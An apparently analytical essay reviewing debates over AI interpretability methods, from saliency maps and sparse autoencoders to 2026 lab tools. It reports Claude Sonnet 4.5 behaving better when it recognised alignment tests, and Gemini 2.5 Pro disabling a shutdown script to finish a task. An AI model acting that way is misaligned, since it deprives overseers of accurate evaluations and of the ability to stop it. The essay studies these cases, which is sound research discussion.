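Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability papers include a random baseline, but there are figures for other kinds of evaluation. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Of these papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% reported a user study. The figures don't measure the quality of the tests, and the model's answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a small sample.

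User studies are much rarer in the wider literature, according to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025). Suh, Smith and colleagues found studies with people in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. They probably missed some, because they looked closely only at the 253 papers with certain keywords about human evaluation.

Not all interpretability research includes statistical checks. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) introduces an automated evaluator that runs the code behind such research. Only 60% of the human-written projects passed its check for statistical significance.

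Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Thirteen had run sanity checks suited to their problem, and twelve had used a quantitative measure. Eight hadn't checked for correctness, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly.

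## What researchers conclude from the record

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this history. Some think it was a mistake to try to explain networks piece by piece. Others think the field kept forgetting what it had already learned. Still others think a method's usefulness matters much more than its age or style.

### The case against taking networks apart

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that interpretability research has repeatedly caused excitement without producing lasting results. They point out that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, roughly a billion times less. If such a short explanation were accurate, one could presumably replace the model with something far simpler. They also argue that a summary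 would leave out rare cases first, and that these are often the dangerous ones. Meteorologists predict the weather without tracing molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise study patterns across the whole network.

They support this with a list of disappointments, including feature visualization, saliency maps, the BERT illusion and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla 70B, in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task. Those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

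Later results support the worry about size, since Shilov and colleagues' small groups of neurons left most prompts unexplained. This is evidence against a complete explanation, but a partial one can still be useful, for example by showing that a classifier relies on snow.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of disappointments is less convincing. They say a 2020 paper found that saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomized a model's layers. Those experiments, by Adebayo and colleagues, date from 2018, and only guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM clearly failed them. A caption in the essay correctly names guided backpropagation, but the main text treats saliency maps as a single method.

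Two of the other examples aren't evidence for favouring whole representations over neurons. In the BERT study, annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, so the same caution applies to directions. SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent, but probes are themselves an older interpretability tool.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. Like the older TCAV, it starts from a direction that represents a concept. They report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks. But steering vectors sometimes have the opposite of the intended effect, and a short instruction often works better. If later exceptions are enough to make a method a disappointment, representation engineering is one too.

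They also point out that removing entire layers often changes a model's behavior very little, and they take this as a sign that individual components reveal little. Redundancy could also explain it, as it did for the number neurons that Lakretz and colleagues studied. Those neurons had a clear function, but removing them did not hurt the model's performance on easy sentences.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives examples of results that lasted. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier than any before it. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to transformers. Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, a broad definition that makes successes easier to find.

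On safety, Potts largely agrees with the critics. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or an activation to find the cause. In August 2025, Potts felt he still had no safety success to point to.

### Two communities studying the same models

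Saphra and Wiegreffe see more continuity, and think a split between two groups of researchers has hidden it. Chris Olah's term "mechanistic interpretability" first appeared in public in the Circuits thread, a series of posts that began in March 2020, in which OpenAI researchers tried to explain neurons through the weights that connect them. Saliency maps were then the main interpretability method for images, and criticism of them was growing, so the new name marked a real difference in approach.

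In 2021, the Circuits researchers turned to language models, where their approach differed much less from existing research. Language researchers had been doing similar work for about five years and had held a workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. Many newcomers had no background in that field and were motivated by the risks of advanced AI. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some people in the AI safety community argued against publishing, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers didn't know the newcomers' community existed.

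Saphra and Wiegreffe give several examples of reinvention or missing credit:

- Neel Nanda's guide to the field credited activation patching to the ROME paper, although others had used it two years earlier.
- SAEs caused great excitement in 2023, but language researchers had been publishing on sparse encodings since at least 2018.
- Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that the representation engineering paper failed to engage with about five years of earlier work. The paper does cite TCAV and linear probes, so a reference alone doesn't settle such a complaint.

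Gradients are the clearest example of an early method coming back into use. By 2023, researchers were finding circuits with attribution patching, which uses gradients and is closely related to the saliency methods that Olah's term "mechanistic interpretability" was meant to exclude.

Warnings may also have been slow to spread between the communities. In 2018 and 2019, language researchers found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Heap and colleagues did not publish their similar warning about SAEs until 2025. The delay fits Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, but a new method would need its own tests even if everyone knew the old results.

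Much of their evidence for reinvention comes from complaints on social media, and both had worked in the older community. The citation record for steering is also more mixed than their account suggests.

They also give the newer community credit. Earlier studies had described individual attention heads, while the work on induction heads explained how two heads cooperate. Newer researchers also intervene on the model more often to check whether an attention pattern matters. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit these researchers with the field's popularity, and many language researchers have since adopted the label "mechanistic". The label can now mean a causal explanation, any study of a model's internals, work by members of the newer community, or interpretability in general.

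### Judging methods by what they can do

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has little interest in the label. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, describes its shift away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable task on current models that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning. It develops something more complicated only if those methods fail.

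The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%, but the model had become better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, much as in activation addition, and SAEs did no better. The vector may also have carried concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused some of it. The DeepMind team considers this unlikely but says researchers need to check for it.

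The team reached this position partly through its own work on SAEs in 2024. It found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately, but couldn't tell how accurate a reconstruction had to be for a given purpose. It learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built from SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

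In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations.

Researchers can also use a task to test their understanding of a model. If a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply, and it does. But success at a task can be misleading, since a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by picking up phrases such as "I should lie now" and then miss lies that lack such phrases.

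Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. He also argues that researchers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working, and that future models may be very different from current ones.

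Gao also disputes that ambitious research lacks measurable progress. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. His team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but in models it had trained to have sparse connections, so this isn't yet progress on explaining ordinary models. He adds that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that researchers can devise, which leaves plenty of room for improvement but also shows that the goal is far away.

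Gao proposes, as one measure, replacing a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations and checking whether the model still performs well. Bills and colleagues tried this kind of replacement on GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023. So the two sides agree that explanations need objective tests, and disagree mainly about whether those tests must resemble practical safety problems.

One reader of Gao's post objected that a model contains too much detail for any person to keep in mind, and that models often compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes experiments hard to interpret. A reader of the DeepMind post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their work would be useful for. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It suggests checking after about two weeks whether an exploration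 is making progress.

### What the laboratories used in 2026

Anthropic's team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be a full account of a model's mechanisms, but that over the past year it has given more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models' written reasoning reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so researchers need ways to monitor its activations directly. They also need to find out why models misbehave, after incidents that included cyberattacks on real people and systems.

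The change partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott, who wanted less investment in full reverse engineering. But the laboratories still study the internals of models, and several of their current tools build on older ideas.

One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. This resembles how Bills and colleagues explained a neuron and then simulated it, except that the text describes a whole activation on one occasion. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked these cases with other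 methods because training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true or readable descriptions. On an auditing benchmark, AI agents with this tool did better than the baselines, and they could succeed without the training data that teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise had searched.

Researchers also use gradients in the Jacobian lens, which averages them over many positions in a text to show which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Some of those gradients are very noisy, as they were in saliency maps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It also calculates the gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, as RelP does. In preliminary results, this version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

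SAEs also remain in use. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) call them a valuable tool in *Circuits Updates*, another Anthropic post. At Goodfire, Cammarata has gone back to single neurons. In a companion to its December 2025 post, Google DeepMind recommends SAEs as one way to generate hypotheses, and probes as monitors that need little extra compute because they reuse calculations the model has already made. The team thinks interpretability is good at producing insights but weak at giving complete or precise explanations, so it would use these tools to look for evidence that a model schemed in a particular case, not to prove that a model is safe.

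### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Researchers could use citation records to test Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, though they would need to do more than count references. They could follow a specific warning, such as the need to compare probes with a random baseline, and measure how long each community took to act on it. If papers that cite the early warnings run the check much more often than papers that don't, the split between the communities probably slowed the field. A shared obstacle, such as the effort involved, is a more likely cause if both groups of papers run the check equally rarely.

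Researchers need to test old and new tools on the same task to inform the argument over methods. They could plant hidden faults in several models and give teams equal time to find them. Some teams would study neurons or use probes or steering vectors, others would use SAEs or natural language autoencoders, and a control group could only send prompts. If the control group did as well as the rest, that would support Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that interpretability has produced almost nothing of practical value. If tools for neurons and circuits beat those for whole representations, that would count against the focus on whole representations that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer.

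Researchers have already run parts of such a trial. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained tools for detection and steering. They also used neurons to study models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Comparisons like these, and the earlier one between SAEs and probes, mostly use tasks where researchers know what they are looking for, which favours probes and steering vectors because they need examples of the target. A fair trial would also have to include faults that nobody had described to the teams.

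Gao's position is harder to test, because he expects full understanding to matter most when models change. Researchers could develop tools on one kind of model and then try them without adjustment on a very different one. If the simple tools failed there and a detailed account of the mechanism still made correct predictions, that would support his view. Nobody can yet test a detailed account this way on a leading model, because no such account exists.
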